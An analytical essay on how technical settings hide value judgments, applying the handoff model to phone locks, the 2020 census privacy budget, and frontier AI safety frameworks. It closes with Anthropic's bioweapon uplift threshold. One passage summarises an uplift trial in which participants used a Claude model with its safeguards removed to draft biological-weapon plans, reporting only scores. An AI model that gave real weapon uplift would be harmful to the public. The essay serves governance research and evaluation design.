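# Values hidden in technical settings: the handoff model applied to safety thresholds, refusal settings and release criteria in frontier AI

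## The handoff model and how frontier models are released

Choosing a number in a technical system often means settling a question of values. For example, a benefits agency might use software to score claims from 0 to 100 for likely fraud, and investigate every claim that scores above 70. Lowering the cut-off to 50 would mean paying fewer false claims but investigating more honest people. A statistician can estimate how many people each cut-off would affect, but how many honest people it is acceptable to investigate to catch one cheat is a value judgment. In *The Hidden Governance in AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2022), Abigail Jacobs and Deirdre Mulligan include a preference between these two kinds of error among the decisions that a government agency should open to public input.

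The companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones, choose many such numbers, cut-offs and rules. Some set how dangerous a model must be before it needs extra protection. Others determine which requests it refuses, or which conditions it must meet before anyone outside the company can use it. Mulligan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech have developed a method for finding the values in settings like these, called the handoff model. It examines what happens when one part of a system replaces another that seems to do the same job.

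### The claim and the five elements

Engineers like modular systems, in which they can replace one part with another that does the same work and leave the rest alone. Mulligan and Nissenbaum (2020), in *The Concept of Handoff as a Model for Ethical Analysis and Design*, call this kind of replacement a handoff. They accept that the parts can be functionally interchangeable, but argue that replacing one can still change the ethics and politics of the system. They are currently most interested in cases where AI takes over work that people used to do, such as labelling images, controlling machines or making decisions.

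The handoff model grew out of social studies of technology and "values in design", a line of research into the moral and political commitments that people build into artefacts, on purpose or not. The sociologist Bruno Latour gave the older tradition one of its standard examples, which *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) retells. An engineer who wants drivers to slow down on a campus road can install a speed bump, which keeps slowing cars after the engineer has left. A police officer at the roadside would slow them too but, unlike the speed bump, could wave an ambulance through.

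*Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens* (Abdu, Chambers and colleagues, 2024) sets out five headings for using the handoff model to describe a system before and after the replacement. The function is what the system does. Mulligan and Nissenbaum include in it both the system's purpose and "how it does what it does", and supposedly equivalent systems tend to differ in the second. The components are the system's human and technical parts. The third heading covers how the components engage with each other, meaning which part acts on which. The mode of action is the manner in which one part acts on another. For example, a locked door and a "no entry" sign both act on a visitor, the door by blocking the way and the sign by conveying an order. The trigger is whatever prompted the change. Of the five, mode of action has been applied furthest from machinery. *Towards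 Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025) applies it to reform inside technology companies, where designing an ethics tool for engineers is one mode and changing company practice or the law is another.

Mulligan and Nissenbaum analysed mobile phone locks and found, as Abdu and colleagues summarise it, that passcodes and later biometric checks shifted both the roles of developers and users and the threats to privacy. Ordinary facts about phones are enough to fill in the five elements. The function, keeping out everyone but the owner, seems constant. A passcode lock compares typed digits with stored ones, while a fingerprint reader compares a measurement of the owner's body with a stored template. The components therefore change, with a sensor, a template and the manufacturer's matching software replacing the owner's memory. The engagement also changes, because the sensor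 reads a finger instead of the owner entering a secret.

When a fingerprint replaces a phone passcode, the mode of action changes most. The owner has to know a passcode and decide to enter it. They can also withhold it, lend it to a partner, or change it after someone has looked over their shoulder. A fingerprint can unlock the phone without the owner's decision, since someone can press a sleeping person's finger to the sensor. If a thief copies the fingerprint, the owner can't change it. The trigger for the switch was that typing a code dozens of times a day is a nuisance, and sensors became cheap enough to make it unnecessary.

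Replacing the passcode with a fingerprint reader also introduced a new setting. A typed code is either right or wrong, but two readings of the same finger never match exactly, so the software computes how similar they are and unlocks the phone if the similarity passes a cut-off. Somebody at the manufacturer chose that cut-off, and so had to make a trade-off between letting strangers in and locking owners out that the passcode hadn't required.

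Goldenfein, Mulligan and Nissenbaum (2019) had already applied the handoff model to self-driving cars in *Through the Handoff Lens*. They distinguish fully driverless cars, cars that assist a driver, and cars connected to a network. All three take over some of the driving, but each redistributes control differently, with different results for the privacy, autonomy and responsibility of the person inside. They trace much of the difference to the interface between car and human. In their account, the components that can take over from one another include regulatory ones as well as human, mechanical and computational ones. This matters for AI releases, where part of the change is from one kind of rule to another. Abdu and colleagues apply the handoff model to the privacy method of the 2020 US census.

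The handoff model has limits, which are more serious for frontier AI than for phones. An analyst needs a "before" to compare with. Phones had passcodes before they had fingerprint readers, but no regulator was deciding which AI models were too dangerous to release when companies published their first policies on the matter in 2023. The analyst therefore has to construct part of the "before" from what a public authority would have done, or from what public authorities do about other hazardous products. The handoff model also doesn't rank the choices it reveals. A fingerprint reader is easier to abuse when the owner is asleep, but it is also more convenient, and people who never bothered with a passcode may now lock their phones. An analyst can list both changes but needs a separate argument about which matters more. The comparison also depends heavily on how the analyst words the function.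 The two locks are nearly equivalent if the function is "keep strangers out", but not if it is "open only when the owner agrees".

### Accountability and the problem of many hands

Whether anyone must answer for a hidden choice is a separate question, one of accountability. People use that word so loosely that Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, likened the concept to a dustbin of good intentions in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defined it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever the actor answers to, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or sometimes a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

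The last condition is contested, since some scholars consider explanation and debate enough. Bovens keeps it because an actor who faces no possible consequences is only providing information. Consequences need not be legal penalties. A minister may have to resign, or an official may lose their reputation, and an ombudsman with no power to punish can still count as a forum if redress tends to follow. Transparency alone does not count as accountability in this sense, because an organisation can publish everything it knows without any particular body examining it. Public consultation before a decision does not count either, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done.

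Bovens was writing about the European Union and its public bodies, and companies fit his definition less neatly. The definition requires an obligation, but that obligation can be informal or even self-imposed; his example is a voluntary audit. A company that submits its decisions to an outside auditor could therefore qualify, provided that the auditor can judge them and the judgment may have consequences. An explanation addressed to no particular audience does not meet the definition.

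Even a forum with real powers needs to know whom to question. In 1996 Nissenbaum described the "problem of many hands". When a computer system causes harm, the most visible and immediate causes are often far removed from the relevant decision, so it is unclear whom to blame. She gave several reasons for this. Companies produce software without any one person being responsible for all the decisions, separate groups of engineers write separate modules, the finished program depends on other programs, and the hardware may also be at fault.

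*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updates the 1996 argument for machine learning. One group defines the task and picks the data, another chooses the type of model, a third trains many versions and keeps the one that scores best on a measure it chose, and others monitor the system in use. Many developers also start from a model that another company trained. The paper links many hands to handoffs as well. When software replaces people, accountability may be lost, because those people were the ones who bore it. Developers can also use statistical error to avoid blame. If they announce that a skin-cancer detector is 94 percent accurate, they can describe each missed tumour as an expected error. Cooper and colleagues call tracing such harms, at least those that come from reused models, a technical challenge that people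 can address. In frontier AI, some of the people involved are easier to identify than the 1996 argument suggests, because companies assign the final decision to particular people.

### How a frontier model reaches the public

A company's safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept, and the first framework appeared in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The twelve policies differ a good deal, but releases under them follow roughly the same sequence of steps.

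The release process starts with tests. Most frameworks cover three dangers: that a model will help someone make a biological weapon, help someone carry out cyberattacks, or automate AI research itself. Testers ask the model expert questions or give it tasks. They may also run a trial in which some novices use the model and others don't, to measure its uplift, meaning how much it improves people's performance on a harmful task. If testers don't try hard enough, a model will look safer than it is. Seven of the twelve companies therefore say they try to draw out a model's full ability, and somebody has to decide when the testers have done enough. Companies commonly test before release, and many also test during training and afterwards.

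The company next compares the results with its capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which its framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Nine of the twelve frameworks had such thresholds, and most companies defined them in words. Microsoft, for example, sorted models into four grades of risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that gave "some assistance" to an expert working on a known threat was a medium risk, and one that gave a moderately skilled person "meaningful uplift" towards the same threat was a high risk. Reasonable people could disagree about where "some" assistance becomes "meaningful" uplift.

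They could also disagree about the baseline for comparison. OpenAI measured a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind measured it against a world without generative AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, describes the tradeoff in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. A fixed historical baseline gives a company a clear standard, but the company may fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards. It can keep up with them if it counts only the risk its own model adds to what is already on the market. But if every company does this, the total risk keeps rising a little with each new model, which the Forum calls "risk creep".

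Unlike a risk threshold, which might set a maximum yearly chance of a given number of deaths, a capability threshold does not directly specify how much harm is acceptable. Nuclear engineers can use risk thresholds because they have records of how often components fail. The Forum concedes that frontier companies mostly estimate risk in qualitative terms, and that their numbers often come from experts' guesses rather than historical data. In practice, companies use a description of what a model can do in place of a judgment about how much danger the public should bear.

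When a model crosses a threshold, the company must add safeguards but can normally still release it. All twelve frameworks include commitments to safeguards. A company may train the model to refuse certain requests, limit who can use it, or run a classifier, a second model that scores requests or answers and blocks those above a cut-off. Eleven frameworks also cover protecting the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. The company then has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. This is a release criterion, a condition the model must meet before the company offers it to users. The wording is again open to interpretation. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. If the safeguards fall short, nine companies commit to holding back the model and eight to stopping its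 development.

Someone then signs off. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that these decisions still rest with senior people, such as chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and the "responsible scaling officers" that some companies appoint. So there is usually a person or a committee to ask. But they work from the results of tests that other people designed, compared with thresholds that other people worded, so their approval covers many judgments they never made.

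The public learns about all this from the system card, the report on tests and safeguards that a company publishes with a model. By then the company has usually made the decision.

### What has replaced what

A short search found no published handoff analysis of frontier AI releases, so applying the handoff model to them extends Mulligan and Nissenbaum's work. In the closest paper, Singhal argues that companies delegate human judgment to a model through its training data, its written principles and the thresholds they test it against, and that people then treat the model as the only source of its failures. But Singhal relies on Latour's actor-network theory and doesn't compare a system before and after a replacement. Writing for Apollo Research in November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues also use "Handoff" in their title, but they mean one particular transfer, in which AI companies delegate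 their research and eventually their decisions to AI agents until no human is involved. Mulligan and Nissenbaum use the term for any replacement of one component by another.

A frontier release involves two replacements. In the first, company policy takes the place of public rules. On a generous reading, its function is the same as a safety regulator's, which is to keep a hazardous product from the public until it is safe enough. The components are different, because company staff and a framework replace an agency and a statute. The mode of action also differs, since a regulator binds a company from outside, whereas a company can amend its own framework, and all twelve have provisions for doing so. The trigger was a gap in public rules, which arose because the technology moved quickly and most of the people who understood it worked for the companies.

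In *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2025) warn that people who use technology to carry out policy can favour some values over others, either unintentionally or while hiding their intent, and that the results then become technical details the public no longer examines. Singhal addresses who decides how much risk is tolerable. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety standard, ties tolerable risk to the current values of society, whereas Meta promised to proceed only if catastrophic risks were within acceptable levels and left itself to judge what those levels were.

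*Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that safety practices, including evaluations, can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that industry controls. The companies have a partial defence, because several wrote frameworks before any law required one. That defence is weaker now that lawmakers have acted, although their rules still leave developers to set their own thresholds. California requires large developers to publish how they define their thresholds, and the European Union's code of practice has its signatories define their own tiers of risk. Even the Frontier Model Forum writes that deciding which trade-offs between risk and benefit are acceptable "requires inclusive public discourse", and it lists this as continuing work.

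The other replacement substitutes numbers for case-by-case judgment. Jacobs and Mulligan, in The Regulatory Review, give the example of EVAAS, a commercial system that rates teachers by changes in their students' test scores. A head teacher who calls someone a poor teacher can be asked why, but the designers of EVAAS answered that question in advance for every teacher when they decided that test scores would represent "teacher quality". One teacher's score went from 6 out of 100 to 96 within a year, which suggests that it was measuring something else. Jacobs and Mulligan want agencies to state the concept they care about and how they turned it into a measurement, and to let outsiders challenge both steps. Administrative law provides some grounds for challenging a government agency that turns a vague word into a fixed number, but none for challenging a private company that sets a threshold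 for its own product.

People can also game numbers. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) cites the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that people who know how others will assess them start to work for the measure and lose sight of its purpose. Abdu and colleagues cite a long literature on how numbers make contested decisions look objective, but also one on how they help debate by giving opponents a common language. The same number can do both. Critics of a benefits agency can attack a published cut-off of 70 far more easily than an investigator's hunch.

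In frontier AI this second replacement is only partial. METR found that xAI and Magic relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the other companies. Microsoft defended its verbal thresholds as more flexible while the science of risk assessment is young. But testers produce scores, so somebody has to decide which score amounts to "meaningful uplift", and a company may publish the phrase without disclosing that decision.

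## The privacy setting in the 2020 US census

For the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau published the number that controlled the privacy of its statistics and the software that applied it. Abdu and colleagues, including Mulligan and Jacobs, used the handoff model to study whether this openness made the Bureau accountable. They conclude that it did so only partly. Outsiders gained real influence over the number, but debate about it drew attention away from other policy choices in the same system.

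### Swapping, and why the Bureau gave it up

The Census Bureau has to publish detailed counts, which states use to redraw voting districts and the federal government uses to allocate hundreds of billions of dollars. But Title 13 of the US Code forbids the Bureau to publish anything that would identify an individual's data. These duties conflict where few people live. *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census* (2021), the Bureau's handbook for people who use the data, gives the example of Bob, the only resident of his census block, the smallest area the Bureau reports on. Anyone who knew Bob's address could find his race in an unaltered table for the block.

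From 1990 to 2010 the Bureau relied heavily on swapping, which exchanged the records of certain households with those of similar households nearby. A neighbour could then not be sure that the person in the table for Bob's block was Bob. The Bureau also suppressed some tables and cells. It kept the details of swapping secret because anyone who learned them might be able to reverse it. Demographers therefore could not tell how far swapping had distorted the figures, and most treated the published counts as true.

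Faster computers and commercial databases weakened this protection. Each published total narrows down the individual records that could have produced it, so an attacker can combine the tables to reconstruct the records and then match them to a database that includes names. The Bureau tried this on its own 2010 tables. According to Gong, in *Transparent Privacy is Principled Privacy* (2020), the Bureau correctly reconstructed as much as 17 percent of the population. It did not release the details of the attack, so outsiders had to take a main reason for the change partly on trust.

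In 2017 the Census Bureau's Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee decided that the old methods would not protect the 2020 census, according to Abowd and Hawes's *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022). The committee, made up solely of senior career executives according to the Bureau's *New DAS Phase*, would also choose the new method's settings.

### What epsilon means

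The new method was differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three other computer scientists introduced in 2006. It adds random noise to counts, and it limits how much any one person's data can affect what the Bureau publishes. The limit depends on a number called epsilon (ε). Let A and B be two versions of the census that differ only in one person's answers, M the procedure that adds noise and produces the tables, and S any set of possible results. Then M satisfies differential privacy if

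Pr(M(A) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(B) ∈ S)

for every such A, B and S, where e is about 2.718. In words, changing one person's data can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e to the epsilon. With an epsilon of 0 the factor is 1, so nobody's answers make any difference and the tables are useless. The Census Bureau's *2010 Demonstration Data Products* (2019) describes a scale running from there to an infinite epsilon, which means perfect accuracy and no privacy.

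With an epsilon of 1, the factor is about 2.7. If a set of tables had a 10 percent chance of appearing with one answer from Bob, it could have at most a 27 percent chance with a different answer. Suppose Alice knows everyone else's answers and considers two races equally likely for Bob. Reading the tables can move her even odds to at most 2.7 to 1, so she can be at most 73 percent confident of either race.

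The Census Bureau (2021) set epsilon for the redistricting data at 19.61, made up of 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for housing. The factor is then about 328 million, so Alice's even odds could in principle become 328 million to 1, which is near certainty. Steven Ruggles, a demographer at the University of Minnesota who had earlier criticised the method as inaccurate, now objected that it gave little privacy. "The inventors of differential privacy regard such a high epsilon as pointless," he said in an Associated Press story that WCNC carried.

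Ruggles had a point about the guarantee, but an epsilon of 19.61 doesn't mean that Alice can identify Bob. It is a worst-case limit for all the redistricting tables together, and the Bureau had to divide it among many counts at every level from the nation down to the block. With the simplest kind of noise, a single count that receives an epsilon of 1 is off by one person on average, and a count that receives 0.01 is off by 100. Many of the published figures therefore contained real noise. But with such a large total, the Bureau couldn't rule out by mathematics alone that someone could combine the tables to expose Bob.

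Epsilon doesn't cover everything, either. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) explains that the Bureau left certain exact counts out of its privacy accounting as a matter of policy. The Bureau also used a variant of differential privacy in which the stated epsilon holds except with a very small probability.

### The five elements

Abdu and colleagues argue that the function grew, although both methods are meant to keep answers confidential. Differential privacy protects against attacks that nobody has yet invented, so it also gave the Bureau a defence if someone later accused it of a breach. Because the method protects answers even when attackers know how it works, the Bureau could now explain it in public.

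Several components changed. Noise replaced swapping, and the Bureau added a step called post-processing, which adjusts the noisy figures so that no table reports a negative or fractional number of residents. Theoretical computer scientists joined the statisticians and demographers who had long worked on the census. The Bureau also published fewer exact counts.

Differential privacy changed how these parts worked together. Bureau specialists using swapping had decided case by case which records to match and which tables to suppress. Under differential privacy, executives made fewer, more abstract decisions, chiefly how large to make epsilon and how to divide it, and the algorithm applied them everywhere. The mode of action also changed. Swapping had protected people through secrecy, and experts could judge only afterwards how well it had worked, whereas differential privacy set a mathematical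 limit that anyone could state before the Bureau published any tables.

Abdu and colleagues name the invention of differential privacy, evidence of new attacks, and the 2010s enthusiasm for "tech for good" as triggers. The role of the enthusiasm is the least certain, because the attacks would have been reason enough and the paper infers that role largely from the timing of events such as the founding of Code for America in 2009 and the United States Digital Service in 2014.

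### What the Bureau disclosed and what it withheld

The Bureau put its source code online. *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* (2020) counted 62,572 lines of Python in a 2018 test version alone. Few town planners can read this code, so the Bureau also released six sets of demonstration data, made by running the 2010 census through versions of the new algorithm. A planner could compare the result for a familiar town with the figure published in 2010. The Bureau also ran webinars and workshops, commissioned explanations for lay readers and held several consultations with tribal leaders.

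Abdu and colleagues treat these materials as boundary objects, a term from the sociology of science for things that groups with different outlooks can use together without first agreeing. For example, a computer scientist could use a demonstration file to study the algorithm, while a county official could use the same file to look for missing residents.

Specialists still struggled to study the algorithm. *Census TopDown* (2022), a study of its effects on redistricting, calls the Bureau "commendably transparent" but the algorithm extremely difficult to analyse. The researchers couldn't run the code on real records, which stay confidential for 72 years, so they used reconstructed 2010 records for Texas. They also built a simplified version of the algorithm to work out how it behaved.

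The Bureau also withheld the noisy measurement files, which contain the figures after noise was added but before post-processing. Post-processing can introduce a bias. If a group has no members in 1,000 blocks, noise pushes about half of those zeros up and half down, and the errors roughly cancel. But if the algorithm then raises every negative figure to zero, only the upward errors remain, and the tables show group members in blocks that have none. When the totals for a larger area have to add up, the algorithm must remove the same number of people from places where the group does live. An analyst with the noisy files could measure and correct for this bias.

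In August 2021 more than 50 researchers, technologists and city officials asked the Bureau to release the noisy files. The Bureau at first refused a freedom-of-information request for them because it worried that more than one "true" data set would confuse the public. It released the noisy files for its 2010 demonstration data in April 2023, about 20 months after the states received their redistricting figures. The details of swapping remained secret throughout, so nobody outside the Bureau could tell whether the new method was less accurate than swapping or whether the Bureau was only more open about its errors.

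### The choices behind the number

Besides setting epsilon, the Bureau had to decide which counts to publish exactly. In 2010 these included the total and voting-age population of every block. In November 2020 the committee reduced the list to the population of each state and, for each block, the number of housing units and the number of facilities such as prisons and dormitories, according to the Census Bureau's *Invariants Set for 2020 Census Data Products* (2020). The published population of every county, city and reservation would now contain noise.

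The National Congress of American Indians (NCAI), which represents tribal nations, had asked the Bureau to treat tribal data like state data. The request seemed to have some chance, because Steven Dillingham, then the Bureau's director, had written to NCAI in July 2020 that the Bureau was considering exact totals for the combined population of all tribal areas within each state. In August, Haaland and Cole (2020), the chairs of the Congressional Native American Caucus, also pressed the Bureau for accurate tribal data and "full and meaningful" consultation.

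The committee refused, saying that exact totals would weaken the privacy guarantee and expose residents in states where very few people live in tribal areas. Instead, it gave tribal areas a larger privacy budget of their own and promised figures at least as accurate as those in its latest test files.

The Bureau's concern is reasonable, because if a state's tribal areas have only a few dozen residents, an exact total gives a clue about each of them. But the committee was also deciding whether tribal nations, which are governments with their own planning and funding needs, should get the same treatment as states. Choosing a value for epsilon doesn't settle that question, since someone could favour a high or low epsilon and take either side.

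Further rules determined how much detail each tribe would receive. In 2010, a tribe or ethnic group needed at least 100 people in an area to get all 71 available tables. For 2020, the Bureau used a sliding scale based on the group's size, according to an Associated Press story in The Independent. More than 80 percent of tribes would not receive the full set of detailed tables they had received for their areas in 2010. In a version of the story carried by KTVZ, Robert Rhatigan, New Mexico's state demographer, said the Bureau had never made this clear to tribes during its consultations.

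Abdu and colleagues blame part of the problem on the way the Bureau framed the debate. It presented privacy and accuracy as a trade-off along a single scale, which implied that the scale had a best point and invited people to argue about where it was. People paid less attention to other questions, such as what confidentiality means and whether accuracy is the right measure of usefulness. Outsiders had no say in whether to adopt differential privacy, because the Bureau saw adopting it as following from its legal duty.

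The claim that epsilon crowded out the other choices is harder to support than the claim that it overshadowed them. NCAI fought over exact counts for months, and state officials did too. FSCPE (2020), a network of state partners that works with the Bureau on population estimates, told the committee in a letter the day before its decision that implausible values in the test data made it impossible to judge properly which counts should stay exact. Organised experts therefore noticed these choices without help, but people with less time or training are more likely to have focused on epsilon.

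### What feedback changed

Feedback from data users led the Bureau to change the algorithm's structure. At a workshop on the first demonstration data, users showed that post-processing was producing distortions that the Bureau itself called "unacceptable". Without the demonstration data, those errors might well have reached the official redistricting figures.

Epsilon also rose steeply. The Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) announced the first big increase, after more than 600 test runs. The last column below shows how much one person's data could change the probability of an output at each stage.

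| Version | Epsilon for people | Epsilon for housing | Total | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration data before April 2021 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | about 90 |
| Demonstration data, April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 | about 199,000 |
| Final redistricting data | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 | about 328 million |

Users influenced more than the total budget. They noticed that the April 2021 data had become less accurate for tribal areas, only five months after the committee's promise, and the Bureau revised how the algorithm grouped those areas. They also found that errors differed between large and small places and between ethnically mixed and uniform ones, so the Bureau adjusted post-processing. It allocated much of the extra budget to counts by race and ethnicity. It rejected requests for nearly perfect block counts, saying that such accuracy would make any working privacy system impossible.

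All the feedback that the Bureau listed in its June 2021 announcement asked for more accuracy or less bias, and none asked for more privacy. Demographers, mapmakers and tribal governments use census data and can see when it is wrong, whereas a typical resident probably doesn't know that the Bureau publishes a table for their block. The Bureau therefore heard mostly from people who wanted accuracy, and it moved epsilon in that direction. The feedback improved the data, but it is weak evidence that the public as a whole approved of the balance between accuracy and privacy.

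Participation was also low at times. For the next release, which covered age, households and housing in more detail, the Census Bureau received 11 comments during its feedback period, in addition to the views of its advisory committees and tribes. It made further changes in response, but the settings already chosen for the redistricting data meant it could do little about some figures, such as the ages of people in institutions.

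### Testing the three lessons

Abdu and colleagues recommend the handoff model as a tool for exposing values. It connects disputes that look unrelated, because the loss of exact block counts and the end of secrecy both followed from the same replacement. But they applied it after the event, to public documents and without interviews. NCAI had identified the problem with tribal totals by mid-2020 using its knowledge of how tribes use the census. No one has tested whether an analyst with the handoff model could have warned the Bureau in 2017.

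They also conclude that boundary objects need trusted experts to introduce them to the communities meant to use them. The best evidence is a July 2022 letter in which NCAI complained that the Bureau's tribal consultations were far too technical for a lay audience and so weren't meaningful. Yet NCAI had its own experts. Its research centre published *2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System* (2021), a review of the demonstration data, and one of its staff had been invited to join the expert group advising on the new system. Trusted experts helped tribes understand the decision and argue about it, but the committee kept the power to make it, and NCAI still lost on exact totals.

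Their remaining lesson is that agencies should open up decisions about values and policy as well as technical design. Dillingham's letter supports this. NCAI had pointed out that the Bureau's accuracy measures included no threshold for acceptable accuracy, and he agreed, explaining that the Bureau would first make sure it was measuring accuracy correctly. Users could therefore see the size of the errors before anyone had told them how much error the Bureau would accept. Values and technical design are harder to separate than the lesson suggests, though. A county official who reported that small towns were gaining phantom residents was both giving technical feedback and complaining about fairness.

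This is a single case, as Abdu and colleagues acknowledge, and a favourable one for accountability. The Bureau had a statutory duty of confidentiality, and it had to deal with Congress, courts and freedom-of-information law. Most of the consultation took place before the decisions were made, and Bovens would not count that as accountability, but Congress and the courts could also question the Bureau afterwards. Alabama sued to stop the new method, though the case was eventually dropped and states drew their maps with the noisy data. A company that chooses its own safety threshold usually has fewer such bodies to answer to.

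### The ban on noise

In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, made the choice of epsilon irrelevant by banning the addition of noise to any of the Bureau's published statistics (*Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products*, 2026). The Bureau must instead publish coarser figures, for example by rounding them or combining areas, and may suppress figures only as a last resort. According to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), a department spokesperson defended the order by saying that indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in the data, but gave no examples when asked.

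John Abowd, the former chief scientist who led the move to differential privacy, expects the ban to remove so much detail that most mapmakers would find the 2030 redistricting data unusable. Bureau officials conceded in August that the ban would make some data impossible to publish (Talking Points Memo, *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*, 2026).

Abdu and colleagues had warned in 2024 that an agency open about its own errors was an easy political target. Opponents had already accused the Bureau of using differential privacy both to help the Trump administration and to harm it. Nobody has shown that openness led to the ban, but swapping, which also altered the data, was used in three censuses with far less controversy. The order took effect immediately and without public comment, according to Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods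 Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026). Data users had spent years arguing about how much noise the Bureau should add, but they had no formal say in 2017 or in 2026 on whether it should add any.

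## Anthropic's threshold for help with biological weapons

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has also published numbers that reflect a judgment about public safety. In May 2025 it wrote that a model that made people up to 2.8 times better at planning a biological attack would keep risk at acceptable levels, while one that made them five times better would create significant additional risk. Outsiders could read these numbers, as they could the Census Bureau's epsilon, but 2.8 and five are limits on a test score. Calling 2.8 acceptable implies a view about how many extra deaths are acceptable, which Anthropic didn't publish.

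### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Regulators of older hazards often state outright how much harm is acceptable, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives several examples. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight hour. For a member of the public, Britain's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death from a plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

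These limits are risk thresholds, which, unlike capability thresholds, account for how many people would misuse the model. A model that would be harmless if nobody wanted to start a pandemic would be very dangerous if thousands of people did, so capability is at best a proxy for risk.

Koessler and her colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, want companies to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, for example how far a model may raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills a thousand people. It would then build a risk model that traces the routes from a model's abilities to that harm, in which a group has the idea, develops the weapon and releases it. Finally, it would use the risk model to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and set the capability threshold there.

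The risk threshold is not used directly because testing a model is much easier than predicting deaths. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which understand their models, and governments, which hold the intelligence about possible attackers. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds, and use risk thresholds to inform those decisions but not dictate them.

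Setting the risk threshold would still be useful. A company that measures cyberattacks and biological attacks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, can avoid being strict about one and lax about the other. It also commits itself to a threshold before the results arrive, when it has less reason to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. But the company then has an incentive to produce low estimates of risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask separate assessors about each stage of an attack so that no single assessor controls the total.

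They consider regulators the most legitimate people to choose the limit, but one survey they cite shows that regulators disagree widely. Across the industries and countries surveyed, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. An AI company that wanted to copy an existing standard could therefore choose between limits that differ by a factor of 100,000.

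### The 2025 uplift trial

In 2025 Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had a capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crossed this threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such a weapon. It then needed stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

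To find out whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic ran an uplift trial, described in the model's May 2025 system card. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. Other participants could also use a Claude model whose safeguards Anthropic had removed, so that refusals wouldn't hide what it could do. The participants came from two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor. The consultancy Deloitte graded their plans with a detailed rubric.

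The control group scored an average of 25 percent (± 13). People with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent (± 13), and people with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, scored 42 percent (± 11). Anthropic reported the uplift, which is each group's score divided by the control group's, as 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. All participants made critical errors, including those who had Claude's help.

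No model could have reached the upper reference value of 5 in this trial, because with a control score of 25 percent, even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4. Anthropic gave an alternative, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but if that means the difference between the two scores, the most a model could achieve was 0.75. Only the lower reference value, which corresponded to a score of 70 percent, could have affected the result.

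The groups were also too small for a precise result. If the ± 13 points describe the spread among individual participants, a rough calculation gives a plausible range of about 1.8 to 3.6 times for Opus 4's uplift, so the true figure could easily have been above or below 2.8.

Still, Anthropic had run a trial and published figures that others could criticise. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and credited only Anthropic with running such a trial.

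### When a company can't rule a threshold out

Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, below the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company still applied the ASL-3 safeguards. It had designed most of its tests to show that a model was safely below a threshold, and it considered 2.53 too close to the limit to show that. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. In *Activating ASL-3 protections*, the company explained that its policy let it apply a higher standard than it was sure a model needed, and that it might remove the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

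This "cannot rule out" rule reflects a judgment about which mistake is worse. Unnecessary safeguards make Anthropic spend money and its classifiers block some legitimate biologists, while leaving out necessary ones could let people die in a pandemic. Most people would probably also err toward extra safeguards, but they might disagree about how far to go. That depends on how sure Anthropic must be before it rules out that a model has reached the threshold.

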